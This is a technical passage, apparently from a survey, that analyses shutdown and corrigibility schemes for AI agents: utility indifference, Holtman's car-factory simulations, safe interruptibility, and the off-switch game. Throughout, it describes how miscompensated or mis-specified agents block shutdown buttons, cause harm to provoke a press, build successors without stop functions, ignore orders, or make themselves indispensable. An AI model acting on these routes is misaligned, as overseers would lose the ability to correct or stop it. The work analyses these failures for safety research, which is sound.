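The rule can even lead a safe agent into a disaster. Suppose the only harmful action is disastrous, and the agent takes it whenever the weight is below 1. If the initial weight is 1.5 and each safe step lowers it by 0.005, the disaster happens on step 102. A target of zero would prevent this drift because the weight would never fall. Starting from zero with the same step size and safe weight, the theorem would limit the agent to 11 violations, however long it ran. But any one of them could be the disaster. The agent would also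 never regain the freedom it lost after a mistake.

The choice of loss can hide differences in severity too. Overman and Bayati compared CCO with a fixed weight in a gridworld where animals are plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. A step that harmed any animals had a loss of 1, however many it harmed. The violation rates were similar, about 22.5 per cent for the fixed weight and 22.9 per cent for CCO, but CCO earned more reward, 70 against 62. They also gave two illustrative 70-step runs for each method, one in each season. Total harm over the two runs was 116 for CCO and 107 for the fixed weight, with CCO causing less harm in summer but much more in winter. They defend this as the correct trade-off because the extra exploration in winter brings more reward. They also say that CCO is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes and should be used alongside monitoring of individual actions.

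The quantilizer's bound weights each action by its cost and holds from the first decision. If the probability of a disaster is at most one in ten thousand per decision, as before, the quantilizer's expected number of disasters over 100 decisions is at most 0.01. If CCO has a target of one in ten thousand, counts a disaster as a loss of 1, and keeps the step size of 0.1 and the safe weight of 1, its bound allows 11 disasters in the first 100 decisions. Over 110,000 decisions the limits are closer, with 22 disasters for CCO and an expected 11 for the quantilizer. CCO doesn't need a trusted distribution over actions, but people must survive the early losses and keep control of the weight. An agent that resists shutdown might also stop anyone from raising its penalty.

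Designers can instead calibrate the weight on test cases before deployment. Lekeufack and colleagues choose the least cautious setting whose average loss on $n$ test cases is at most $\varepsilon - (1-\varepsilon)/n$, which guarantees an expected loss of at most $\varepsilon$ on the next case. The guarantee requires that the test cases be statistically interchangeable with the next one and that greater caution never increase the loss. For a limit of one in ten thousand, designers need at least 9,999 test cases, and with exactly that number the loss must be zero on every case.

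*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that caution never increase the loss. It uses data from a safe reference policy to decide how aggressively an untested policy may act, with a guarantee that applies from the start of deployment. The reference policy plays a similar role to the quantilizer's base distribution. However, the theory covers only bounded losses, so designers must still decide how large a disaster to allow for.

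## Utility indifference: what an error in the compensation does

People can adjust an agent's penalty only while they control the agent, and an agent with a reason to resist correction may take that control away. Utility indifference is meant to remove that reason by compensating the agent, in utility, for shutting down. The main proofs assume that the compensation is exactly right. If it is slightly wrong, the incentive to interfere is also slight, but the agent's behaviour changes abruptly once that incentive exceeds the utility it would lose by interfering.

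### The construction

Stuart Armstrong's 2010 paper *Utility indifference* describes a person in a room with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI could seize the detonator. But if it valued its own destruction as much as a successful defection, it would probably not bother, because a plan without that step is simpler. Armstrong's method makes an AI indifferent between two possible results of an event, such as a quantum measurement wired to the explosives, without requiring anyone to understand the AI's utility function. For every history up to the event, the method shifts the utilities that follow one result until their average equals the average for the other. Armstrong proves that an agent maximizing the shifted utility makes the same decisions before the event whatever the probabilities of the two results.

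Soares and colleagues apply the idea to the shutdown button. Let $N$ be the normal utility that the agent expects from an action if nobody presses the button, $S$ the shutdown utility that it expects if somebody does, and $p$ the probability of a press. Without a press, the agent receives its normal utility. After a press, it receives the shutdown utility plus a compensation $f = N - S$. The value of the action is then

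$$(1-p)\,N + p\,(S + f) = N.$$

The agent's expected utility no longer depends on $p$, the probability of a press. If $N$ is 10 and $S$ is 2, the compensation is 8, and the agent expects a utility of 10 however likely a press is. It still shuts down after a press, because the compensation is by then a constant and only the shutdown utility depends on what the agent does next. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not give up any normal utility, however little, merely to change the probability of a press.

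### A wrong compensation

Suppose that the agent receives $f + d$ instead of $f$. The same algebra gives a value of $N + pd$, so changing the probability of a press by $x$ is worth $x$ times $d$. If $d$ is negative, the agent gains by making a press less likely, and if it is positive, by making one more likely. It interferes exactly when $x|d|$ is greater than the cost of interfering, $c$. In the terms of the margin lemma, $c$ is the margin and $x|d|$ is the error. (This derivation is an exercise and not a published theorem.)

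In the table, the probability of a press is 0.1, the agent loses 0.5 if it blocks the button, and people lose 1,000 whenever they need to press it and can't.

| Compensation too low by | Gain from blocking, before the cost | Agent's choice | People's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | leaves the button alone | 0 |
| 3 | 0.3 | leaves the button alone | 0 |
| 4.9 | 0.49 | leaves the button alone | 0 |
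| 5.1 | 0.51 | blocks it | 100 |
| 6 | 0.6 | blocks it | 100 |
| 60 | 6 | blocks it | 100 |

The incentive is proportional to the error, but the loss jumps from 0 to 100 as the error passes 5 and then stays there. (With a softmax agent, which chooses better options with higher probability but not with certainty, the loss would change more gradually.) The losses in this example never exceed 20 times the error, so they do have a linear bound. But the constant 20 depends on how much utility the agent gives up by blocking. If it gave up 0.005, the constant would be 2,000, and if it gave up nothing, no constant would be large enough.

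Soares and colleagues found a similar threshold for an agent that receives a fixed payoff for shutting down. They remark that a payoff near the right value may be enough while manipulation is hard, but that it must be closer as manipulation gets easier. A more capable agent will probably find easier ways to interfere, so an error that was harmless at first may become harmful.

As with the margin lemma, the jump averages out over the situations the agent meets. If $p$ is always 0.1 and blocking always lowers the agent's utility by at least 0.5, an average error of 0.25 limits blocking to 5 per cent of those situations. But a test may misestimate this average, because an agent that maximizes $N + pd$ favours actions that make an overcompensated shutdown likely.

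### The tolerance shrinks when a press is likely

Blocking the button lowers the probability of a press from $p$ to zero, so the agent tolerates a shortfall in compensation of up to $c/p$, where $c$ is the utility it loses by blocking. If $c$ is 0.5, the agent tolerates a shortfall of 5 when $p$ is 0.1, 1 when $p$ is 0.5, and about 0.5 when a press is almost certain. An agent whose compensation is 3 too low leaves the button alone until the probability of a press exceeds one in six. It could therefore comply through months of ordinary work and resist only once its operators had decided to switch it off.

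Excess compensation is more dangerous when presses are rare. An agent that can raise the probability of a press from 0.1 to 1 gains 0.9 times the excess. If causing the press also lowers its utility by 0.5, the safe range in this example runs from 5 too low to about 0.56 (0.5/0.9) too high. Soares and colleagues point out that an overcompensated agent without access to its own button might deliberately cause harm to make its programmers press it.

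### Where the error comes from

The simplest scheme fixes the payment in advance, so the payment is wrong as soon as the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery, it loses more from a shutdown than the payment covers. Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulates an agent that runs a car factory. In each step it can build ten cars, or build nine petrol cars and lobby for an earlier or later press of a button that stops petrol-car production. A petrol car earns 2 before the press and −2 afterwards. Holtman varied the reward for an electric car after the press. The agent did not lobby when this reward was 2, but it lobbied for a later press at 1.5 and for an earlier one at 2.5. Small deviations from 2 should not cause lobbying, because the agent builds one fewer petrol car when it lobbies. If one lobbying action buys one more step of petrol-car production,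 it is worthwhile only when an electric car earns less than about 1.8. Holtman's values were half a unit apart, too far to show this tolerance.

If the agent instead computes the compensation as it goes along, $d$ measures how far the compensation differs from the agent's own expectations. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, assume that the agent knows the true model of the world, but add that if it does not, the designers should do all the calculations in the agent's model. Suppose the agent expects 20 from continuing when the true value is 10. A compensation based on 20 leaves it indifferent, while one based on the true value leaves it 10 short. Indifference therefore holds despite any error in the objective or the world model, as the quantilizer's cap does, provided that the agent uses the same objective and model to plan and to calculate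 its compensation.

Even then the agent has to estimate $N$, the utility it would expect without a press, and this is hardest when a press is likely. Suppose it averages over 10,000 simulated futures whose utilities have a standard deviation of 10. At a press probability of 0.1, about 9,000 of them contain no press, and the typical error in $N$ is 0.1. At 0.99, only about 100 contain no press, and the typical error is 1, which is twice the tolerance when blocking lowers utility by 0.5. If the agent is certain of a press, the average is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Armstrong warned of such a division in 2010. When it occurred in Holtman's simulator, the simulator used zero for the undefined value, and the agent lobbied to delay the press.

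Armstrong suggests a check that would also measure $d$. Given a cruder version of the AI's utility function that they can understand, people can test whether the two averages agree for any group of histories they can distinguish. But if the compensation is 6 too high in half of a group's histories and 6 too low in the other half, the averages agree and the test doesn't detect the errors.

### When avoiding the button is free or useful

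There is no safe range if the AI system loses no utility by interfering. Carey illustrates either side of that point with two games that reuse the sign error described earlier. The system always obeys a shutdown instruction, but it can take a route that avoids the state where the human can give one. Shutting down gives it the utility it would otherwise have expected from that state onward. In 5 per cent of cases, the error leads the system toward an outcome that reduces the human's utility by 50.

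In the first game, the detour leaves the system slightly worse off, so the system passes through the button state. The human shuts it down if it is faulty and can secure an average of 0.9. In the second game, a faulty system takes the detour because it brings a trivial benefit. The 5 per cent chance of losing 50 then makes the human's expected result negative, whatever instructions the human gives. Carey considers the second game just as realistic, since a system might find another use for the button's hardware or computing resources.

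In both games the compensation matches what the system expects at the button, so $d$ is zero, and only the sign of $c$ differs. More accurate compensation would not help. Designers could overcompensate the system for shutdown to offset the benefit of the detour, but they would need to know how large that benefit is, and the excess would give the system a reason to seek a shutdown. Carey also considers keeping the system exactly indifferent and telling it to defer to the human in a tie. It would then face a tie whenever it could shut down, so it would always defer and have no autonomy.

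Holtman reproduced the jump in the car factory, with a better compensation formula. If pressing or disabling the button reduced that step's production by 1 per cent, the agent did neither. If it left production unchanged, the agent was indifferent, and if it raised production by 1 per cent, the agent pressed or disabled the button. Holtman's remedy is to make interference difficult. For example, the agent could keep its normal objective only while it receives regular messages signed with a secret key. People would then "press the button" by stopping the messages. To disable this button, the agent would have to break the encryption or attack the centre that sends the messages. In the notation above, the added difficulty raises $c$ and widens the safe range, though nobody can be sure of having found the easiest attack.

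### Successors without a button

An exactly compensated agent has no reason to give its successors a shutdown button. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent that writes the control software for heavy construction machinery. Suppose that omitting a working stop function raises $N$ by 0.01 and lowers $S$ by a million. The compensation rises to cover the whole fall in $S$, so the agent's value is just $N$, and it omits the stop function. Soares and colleagues prove that it does so however small the gain in normal utility and however large the loss in shutdown utility.

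No bound in terms of $d$ can limit this loss, because it occurs when $d$ is zero. The loss arises because the construction makes the agent behave before a press exactly like one that expects no press. Requiring the agent to preserve the button above all else would not be a good solution either, since it might use valuable resources to check repeatedly that it could still shut down.

One of Holtman's experiments suggests a compromise. He multiplied the compensation by 0.9, and the agent then built a second production line that it could stop. It also acquired a weak incentive to lobby. A short calculation, again not a published one, shows how the two effects are related. If designers withhold a share $h$ of the compensation, the agent's value becomes

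$$(1 - hp)\,N + hp\,S.$$

The agent now gives the shutdown utility a weight of $hp$, which gives it both a reason to preserve the button and a reason to block it. Suppose that $N$ is 10 and $S$ is 2, that blocking the button carries a utility penalty of 0.5, and that building a stop function carries a penalty of 0.01, while not having one would lower $S$ by 20. If $h$ is 5 per cent, the agent builds the stop function whenever the probability of a press is above about 1 per cent, and it never blocks the button. A deliberate error can therefore be safer than exact compensation, as long as blocking has a known minimum penalty. If blocking has no penalty, any shortfall in compensation is enough to make the agent block the button.

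### Shutting down after bad news

When $N$ is an average over the futures in which nobody presses the button, exact compensation also gives the agent a reason to arrange a press in the bad futures, because this raises the average. Soares and colleagues give the example of a coin that is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. An agent that only watches expects 5. If it builds a small arm that presses the button after tails, the only futures without a press are those with heads, so it expects 10. It therefore builds the arm, which violates the requirement that it not cause a press. An agent without access to its button might instead commit itself to acting destructively after a disappointment, so that people press the button.

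Holtman avoids this by calculating the compensation from the state of the world when the button is pressed. The first part of the compensation is what an agent with the normal reward could still achieve from that state, so the compensation doesn't make up for a lost bet. In his simulation, an agent with the earlier formula took an even-money bet with a 30 per cent chance of winning, while one with the new formula took it only when the chance was 50 per cent or more. When the agent with the new formula did bet, it still built the arm, because the arm was free.

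### Armstrong and O'Rourke's methods

Armstrong and O'Rourke use one example to describe several related methods. A robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and looks are right two times out of three. Humans check 1 per cent of attendees, correct any mistake and deduct a point from the robot's total. The robot later works at the bar, where it earns a point for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband. A robot that maximizes its total gives everyone a wristband and averages 0.99 points per person, compared with 0.50 if it gives them only to people who look old enough.

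One remedy is to give the robot a corrective reward when its objective changes. This reward equals what the robot would have received under its first objective minus what it now expects to receive under the second. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that the robot then acts optimally for the first objective before the change and for the second afterwards. The theorem covers only exact compensation. It also takes the time of the change as given, so it does not involve the probability of a press.

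They do comment on one inexact version. A robot with an exact correction would lose nothing by deleting the correction, so they suggest subtracting only a share $1-\epsilon$ of the expected second reward. They say the theorem would likely still hold for small $\epsilon$, but give no proof. Their example shows how small $\epsilon$ has to be. When the robot gives a wristband to someone who looks too young, it loses 1/300 of a point in extra expected fines and raises the chance of a later sale by 297/300. The robot therefore gives everyone a wristband once $\epsilon$ exceeds 1/297, or about 0.34 per cent.

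The loss on the robot's first objective does have a proportionate bound. Before the change, the robot maximizes its first reward plus $\epsilon$ times its second, so it can lose at most $\epsilon$ times the range of the second. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ that is 0.01 points per person, and the actual loss is about 0.002. But the share of underage attendees with wristbands rises from 33 to 99 per cent, which barely affects the first objective because humans check so few people.

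Other methods in the paper make a reward depend on an event that the agent can't influence, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call unriggable. For example, a robot's reward for serving a drink could depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had always checked identity cards. The theorems require that the agent have no influence on the event at all. If an action could shift the event's probability by $x$, the agent would gain $x$ times the difference between the two rewards. There would again be a threshold, with the agent taking the action when this gain exceeded the reward it gave up by acting.

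### Holtman's proof and the condition it needs

Holtman tried to solve the problem that Soares and colleagues had left open, including how to make the agent preserve the button. His agent's reward function is part of the simulated world, so the agent can change it or lose it. He proves that before the button is pressed, the agent acts exactly like one with the normal reward function, and afterwards exactly like one with the shutdown reward function. The proof's main condition is utility preservation, meaning that in every situation the agent's best choice leaves its reward function intact. The first version of the proof also requires that nothing in the world react to which reward function the agent has.

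The agent preserves its utility function only while the gain from changing it stays below a threshold. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent free petrol cars if it deletes its own compensation term. The agent refused four cars but accepted six, and then lobbied to delay the button press. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, after which the agent refused 5,004 cars and accepted 5,006. Each car is worth 2, so the penalty raised the threshold by 5,000 cars, but the agent's behavior still changed abruptly there. A larger penalty would raise the threshold further, but Holtman warns that the agent might then spend heavily on protection against meteorites, or give in to barely credible threats against its reward function.

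The second condition fails because the agent can inflate the compensation, which subtracts what an agent with the shutdown reward would earn. It can do this by building a device that detects such an agent and sabotages its production. The device never goes off in reality, because the real agent has a different reward function, but it lowers the amount subtracted. In simulations, the agent built the device and then lobbied for an early press. Holtman's first remedy, the only part of the paper that allows for a small error, is to put shielding and noise around the agent's computer. This would make the two quantities equal to within a very small amount, and the agent would not build a detector if it would lose more by building it than it could gain. But an agent with a flawed understanding of physics might believe in a detector that could never work, so Holtman also gives a revised formula that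 needs only the utility-preservation condition.

To make the agent preserve what it needs for shutdown, Holtman subtracts 10,000 from its reward whenever the value that an agent with the shutdown reward could achieve falls below a minimum, which he sets at 5. A small error in the agent's estimate of this value should do limited harm, because if the estimate is wrong by at most $e$ and the agent avoids the penalty, the true value is at least $5 - e$. However, the penalty discourages only damage that the shutdown reward measures. Holtman's shutdown reward counts finished cars, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to put a stop function in a machine that builds only engines. For such machines, he relies on the expectation that a capable agent will want to keep control of them anyway.

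The theorem does not cover an agent that preserves its reward function or computes its compensation only approximately. Holtman lists graceful degradation as an open problem and suggests that a proof would have to start from a weaker condition than exact equality, such as two agents acting alike until one of them loses its reward function.

### Safe interruptibility

A learning agent may learn to avoid interruptions because they lower its rewards, even if it makes no calculation about shutdown. In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) define conditions under which an agent will not learn to prevent or seek interruptions. They prove that Q-learning already satisfies these conditions and that Sarsa, a similar algorithm, does so after a simple change. For deterministic computable environments, they extend the result to ideal agents that no real computer could run.

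Q-learning and Sarsa differ in how they value the next step. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available there, so its update doesn't change if an operator forces a different action. Sarsa uses the value of the action the agent takes, even if it was forced. Suppose the agent would have chosen an action worth 10 and the operator forces one worth 2. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the interruption lowers Sarsa's updated estimate by $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 8 = 0.72$. The correction Armstrong and O'Rourke describe adds this 0.72 back.

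An error in this correction has a proportionate effect on the learned values. Let $b$ be the largest error in the correction, measured before multiplication by the learning rate, and let $p$ be the highest probability of an interruption in any state. By the usual argument for discounted rewards, the long-run error in the learned values is at most $pb/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With $p = 0.1$, $b = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 0.05. This too is an exercise, since Orseau and Armstrong's result is about algorithms that ignore interruptions exactly. The error can't reverse the order of two actions whose values differ by more than 0.1, but it can completely change the agent's choice between actions that are closer in value.

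Safe interruptibility concerns only what an agent learns from interruptions. If disabling the button makes the task slightly easier, as in Carey's second game, a Q-learning agent will learn to disable it as it would learn any other useful step.

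## Deference to an off switch when the agent's model is wrong

Utility indifference compensates an agent for shutting down, whatever the human's reason for ordering it. In the off-switch game, the agent defers because the human's decision carries information about what the human wants. Its willingness to defer depends on its beliefs about the action and about the human, and either can be wrong. A proportionate bound limits the loss from a wrong belief if the agent considers the true situation possible, but gives no useful guarantee if the agent has ruled that situation out.

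### The value of waiting

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists three principles for agents of this kind: the agent's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues reduced the shutdown problem for such an agent to a decision about one action. The agent can take the action at once, bypassing the human or disabling the switch; switch itself off, for a utility of 0; or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the agent off. The human knows the action's utility $U$, while the agent has only a probability distribution for it.

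A rational human allows the action if $U$ is positive and stops it if $U$ is negative, so waiting is worth $E[\max(U,0)]$ to the agent. Since $\max(U,0)$ is never less than $U$ and never less than 0,

$$E[\max(U,0)] \;\ge\; \max(E[U],\,0).$$

The right-hand side is the most the agent can expect without the human. Waiting is therefore never worse, and is strictly better if the agent thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

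Suppose the action's utility $U$ is +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average, and waiting for a rational human is worth 8. The difference of 4 is the expected harm that the human prevents. The gain from waiting depends on the human's knowledge of $U$. If a random fault switched the agent off with probability $q$, regardless of $U$, waiting would be worth only $4(1-q)$.

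An agent has less incentive to wait when it is more confident. If its belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 12, waiting for a rational human is worth about 3.1 more than acting. With a standard deviation of 4, the advantage is about 0.3. Making the agent as uncertain as possible doesn't solve this, because it then couldn't pick out useful actions to propose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the agent creates the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that excess uncertainty reduces that value more when the agent has more actions to choose from.

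### A human who makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. They model a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake, and an agent with a normally distributed belief. If $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of that belief, and $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action of utility $U$, waiting beats the best alternative by

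$$\sigma^2\,E[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C).$$

Here $\pi'$ is the slope of $\pi$, and $C$ is the event that the human overrules the agent's best guess. The first term is large when the agent is uncertain and the human responds to the action's true value. The second term is what the agent would lose if the human overruled it just as often but at random.

Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, removed both of these assumptions. They showed that the agent's choice depends on only five numbers, whatever its belief and whatever kind of mistakes the human makes. Let $p$ be the probability that the action is bad, $G$ the average gain if it is good and $L$ the average loss if it is bad. Let $h_1$ be the probability that the human stops a good action, and $h_2$ the probability that the human allows a bad one. Waiting is then worth

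$$(1-p)(1-h_1)\,G \;-\; p\,h_2\,L.$$

If the human errs 10 per cent of the time in both cases, the example looks like this:

| Agent's choice | If the action is good (80%) | If it is bad (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4.0 |
| Wait | 9 | −2 | 6.8 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Waiting is still the best choice, but this depends on which mistakes the human makes. If a supervisor stops every bad action but also 60 per cent of good ones, waiting is worth 3.2, less than acting is worth, so the agent acts without asking. People who want this kind of agent to defer to them therefore have to avoid stopping it needlessly.

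### What a wrong belief costs

All these values are averages under the agent's own beliefs. Suppose that the human's error rate is $h$ in both cases. By the formula above, waiting is better than acting by

$$\big[(1-h)L + hG\big]\,p \;-\; hG,$$

which is $19p - 1$ in the example. The agent waits only if it believes that the probability of the bad case is above 1/19, or about 0.053. The true probability in the table below is 0.2.

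| Believed probability of the bad case | Expects from waiting | Expects from acting | Choice | True loss | Chance of the bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 6.80 | 4.00 | waits | 0 | 2% |
| 0.06 | 8.34 | 8.20 | waits | 0 | 2% |
| 0.05 | 8.45 | 8.50 | acts | 2.8 | 20% |
| 0 | 9.00 | 10.00 | acts | 2.8 | 20% |
| 0.85 | −0.35 | −15.50 | switches off | 6.8 | 0% |

An agent whose estimate is 0.05 expects to gain only 0.05 by not asking, but it loses 2.8 on average and makes the bad outcome ten times as likely.

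The loss nevertheless has a proportionate bound. (This derivation is an exercise and not a published theorem.) Let $\hat p$ be the believed probability. The agent acts without asking only if $19\hat p \le 1$, so its loss compared with waiting satisfies

$$19p - 1 \;\le\; 19p - 19\hat p \;=\; 19\,(p-\hat p).$$

The same argument covers an agent that waits when it should act. For $\hat p = 0.05$ the bound is 2.85, close to the true loss of 2.8. If the bad case is so likely that the agent should switch itself off, the constant can rise to about 21. As with the margin lemma, the bound on lost utility changes gradually, but the agent's behaviour jumps from never asking to always asking as its belief rises past the threshold.

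The constant grows with the stakes. If the loss in the bad case is 2,000 instead of 20, the constant is 1,801 and the threshold is 1/1,801, or about 0.00056. Suppose the true probability is 0.002 and the agent believes it is 0.0005. The agent acts without asking and loses 2.6 on average, almost as much as before, from an error a hundredth of the size. Higher stakes also make the agent ask at much lower probabilities. If it believes the probability is 0.01, it acts without asking at the original stakes but waits at the higher ones. In both cases the constant is slightly below the largest possible loss, so the bound is not vacuous, but keeping the expected loss below 1 requires an error of at most 0.05 in the first case and 0.0006 in the second. By the usual statistical rule, designers would need about 5,400 trials without a bad outcome to show that the probability is below the second threshold.

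A wrong estimate of the human's error rate, $h$, has a similar effect. With $p$ at 0.2, waiting beats acting by $4 - 12h$, so an agent that thinks the human errs more than a third of the time acts without asking. The loss is at most 12 times the error in $h$. If both estimates are wrong, the loss is at most 19 times the error in $p$ plus 20 times the error in $h$.

Even with accurate beliefs, the agent defers only if it has no better source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might disable its switch, learn about the human's preferences in some other way and then decide. If the agent would misjudge the action only 5 per cent of the time after its own investigation, this plan is worth 7.4 in the example, compared with 6.8 for waiting.

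### Orders that the agent can disobey

In the game, an agent that waits hands over the decision, but a real agent might ask, hear the answer and reconsider. If it believes the action has a 0.05 probability of being bad, it considers a mistaken order to stop (probability 0.095) about twice as likely as a correct one (0.045), and it expects to gain about 0.36 by ignoring the order. The threshold for obeying is 1/19, the same as for waiting, because both decisions depend on how the harm of a bad action compares with the loss from a mistaken stop.

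Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order from a human at each step. The robot uses all the orders so far to estimate the human's preferences, represented as weights on features such as speed or comfort, then takes the action that is best according to that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and that the robot with the correct model always obeys only if the human is perfectly rational. The worse the human's orders are, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying some of them.

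A robot may misjudge how rational the human is. This error can change the behaviour of the robot that would be optimal if its model were correct. It does not affect a robot that uses the maximum likelihood estimate, meaning the preferences under which the observed orders are most probable. A wrong rationality level multiplies all the estimated weights by the same factor, so the best action stays the same. This second robot tolerates this one kind of error, whatever its size, as the quantilizer tolerates errors in its objective.

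Errors in the list of features matter more. In simulations with ten true features, a robot with extra, irrelevant features was more obedient than one with the correct list, and still did better than a robot that always obeyed. A robot with missing features was less obedient than it should have been and could do worse than one that always obeyed.

A robot's model can even rule out an order completely. Milli and colleagues describe three actions with feature values (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Whatever the weights, the middle action is never strictly better than both of the others. If the middle action were shutting down, the robot would never have a positive reason to obey a shutdown order, however many times the human repeated it.

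### Errors outside the agent's model

Carey builds his games on Milli and colleagues' model, but lets the system's reward function contain an error that the system doesn't know about. In the first game, the system chooses between a safe path worth 1 and the risky path described earlier, worth $2 - 52\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The human, who knows $\theta$, recommends a path. The sign error (a plus in place of the minus) occurs in 10 per cent of cases, independently of $\theta$.

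A system with the sign error values the risky path at 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so learning $\theta$ can't change its choice, and it ignores the recommendation. In the 5 per cent of cases where the system has this error and $\theta$ is 1, the human loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other 95 per cent of cases can contribute at most 1.9, so the expected result is negative whatever the human's strategy. The value-loss lemma bounds the loss at 208, which is uninformative because the best and worst results in the game differ by only 52.

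Carey then adds ways to shut the system down:

| Change to the game | What a system with the sign error does | What the human can secure on average |
|---|---|---|
| None | takes the risky path | less than 0 |
| The human can order a shutdown partway along the risky path | ignores the order | less than 0 |
| Hard-coded obedience to that order | shuts down | 0.9 |
| Hard-coded obedience, with a route around the place where the order works | takes the other route | less than 0 |
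| Hard-coded obedience, with a large reward for shutting down | shuts down | 0 |

The figure of 0.9 comes from recommending the safe path and ordering a shutdown if the system takes the risky one. A working system earns 1 in 90 per cent of cases, and a faulty one is shut down for 0. This protection disappears once the system can avoid the place where it would have to obey. It knows that the human's orders are sometimes mistaken, so only the detour reliably prevents a shutdown. A large reward for shutting down removes the reason for the detour, but a working system then shuts down too and achieves nothing. (Carey's games with utility indifference, described in the previous section, also fail when a detour brings the system a small benefit.)

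The sign error has such a large effect because the system gives it a probability of zero. In the off-switch game, an agent that gives the bad case a probability of zero has no reason to wait for a human who sometimes makes mistakes. More evidence doesn't help, because Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero.

### Broader priors and tests for a wrong model

*Should Robots be Obedient?* offers two remedies for wrong models. Designers should err toward a model that is too complex rather than too simple, and the robot should test its model before relying on it.

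Carey's second game shows how well a broader prior can work. Suppose the system assigns a probability $z$ to a sign error in its own reward function, and the human orders a shutdown 99 per cent of the time when it is needed and 1 per cent when it is not. When a faulty system receives the order, a sign error with $\theta = 1$ is the most natural explanation, because otherwise the order must be a mistake. A calculation that is not Carey's shows that the system obeys if $z$ is above about 1.1 per cent. The true rate of sign errors is 10 per cent, so the designers could underestimate it by a factor of almost nine and the system would still obey.

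But this works only for errors the designers thought to include. Carey argues that an agent would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that exact Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Designers would have to use approximations, which could contain their own errors. A prior over faults in the reward function also doesn't cover a fault in the code that interprets orders.

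Milli and colleagues propose a test that starts with a period in which the robot always obeys. For each order, the robot checks whether it would have chosen the same action after learning from that order alone. A robot with a good model almost always would, so if the agreement rate is too low, the robot concludes that its model is wrong and keeps obeying. In simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved the results of robots whose models were missing features, without worsening the results of the others. The test can't detect a fault that doesn't affect the trial orders. If a missing feature matters in one situation out of a hundred, there is about a 90 per cent chance that it won't matter in any of the ten orders.

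Carey also constructs a fault that no number of trial orders would reveal. The system's code treats two different actions as one and always performs the worse of the two. During the trial, the human keeps ordering the better action. The system records each order as perfectly predicted, so it passes the test, and from then on it performs the worse action. If the better action is shutting down, the system ignores every later order to shut down.

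The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Milli and colleagues want robots eventually to decide for themselves when to obey, but to err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable. Carey accepts that a shutdown button works only if some part of the system does, but the two sides disagree about which part. In an assistance game (any model in which an agent serves preferences it has to learn), obedience depends on the prior, the reward model and the model of the human. Carey would make it depend on a small module, with verified code, that can override everything else, and he thinks the same framework could describe such a system. The system would still need a reason to keep the module and not avoid it, even when its other parts are faulty, and Carey's own games show that this is hard to arrange.

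### When the agent knows something the human does not

The original game assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives each side private information. In its main example, an agent has obtained code to delete a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the agent knows whether the code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

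| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the agent always asks, the user does best to allow the code on version 2.0 and refuse it on version 1.0, for an average of 1. The best plan is for the agent to run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code, for an average of 7/4. The agent then bypasses a perfectly rational user half of the time, even though it has the right objective and accurate beliefs.

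If every unapproved action counts as a violation, the violation rate in this game is 50 per cent even when the error is zero, so no theorem can establish that violations vanish as the error shrinks. Garber and colleagues prove that an agent can always defer without loss if the human knows everything the agent knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information, or the agent less, can make the agent defer less often. Limited communication between them can have the same effect.

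Their model assumes that both sides know the rules and payoffs of the game, so it leaves out implementation error. The value-loss lemma fills part of the gap. If both sides follow the plan that would be best under payoffs that are wrong by at most $e$, the plan loses at most $2e$ of true utility. This covers only a mistake that they share. (Nayebi's design, the subject of the next section, also uses this game.)

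### Shutdown instructability

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) define conditions on an agent's behaviour and leave open what motivates it. A human is vigilant if they request a shutdown whenever one is needed, even if they also request it at other times. An agent is obedient if a request guarantees that it and its subagents shut down. An agent is shutdown instructable if it is obedient and keeps the human vigilant. Carey and Everitt point out that such an agent could still avoid shutdown by making itself so indispensable that shutting it down would do serious damage, because a vigilant human would then have no need to request it. The agent could also manipulate the human's mood or preferences in other respects.

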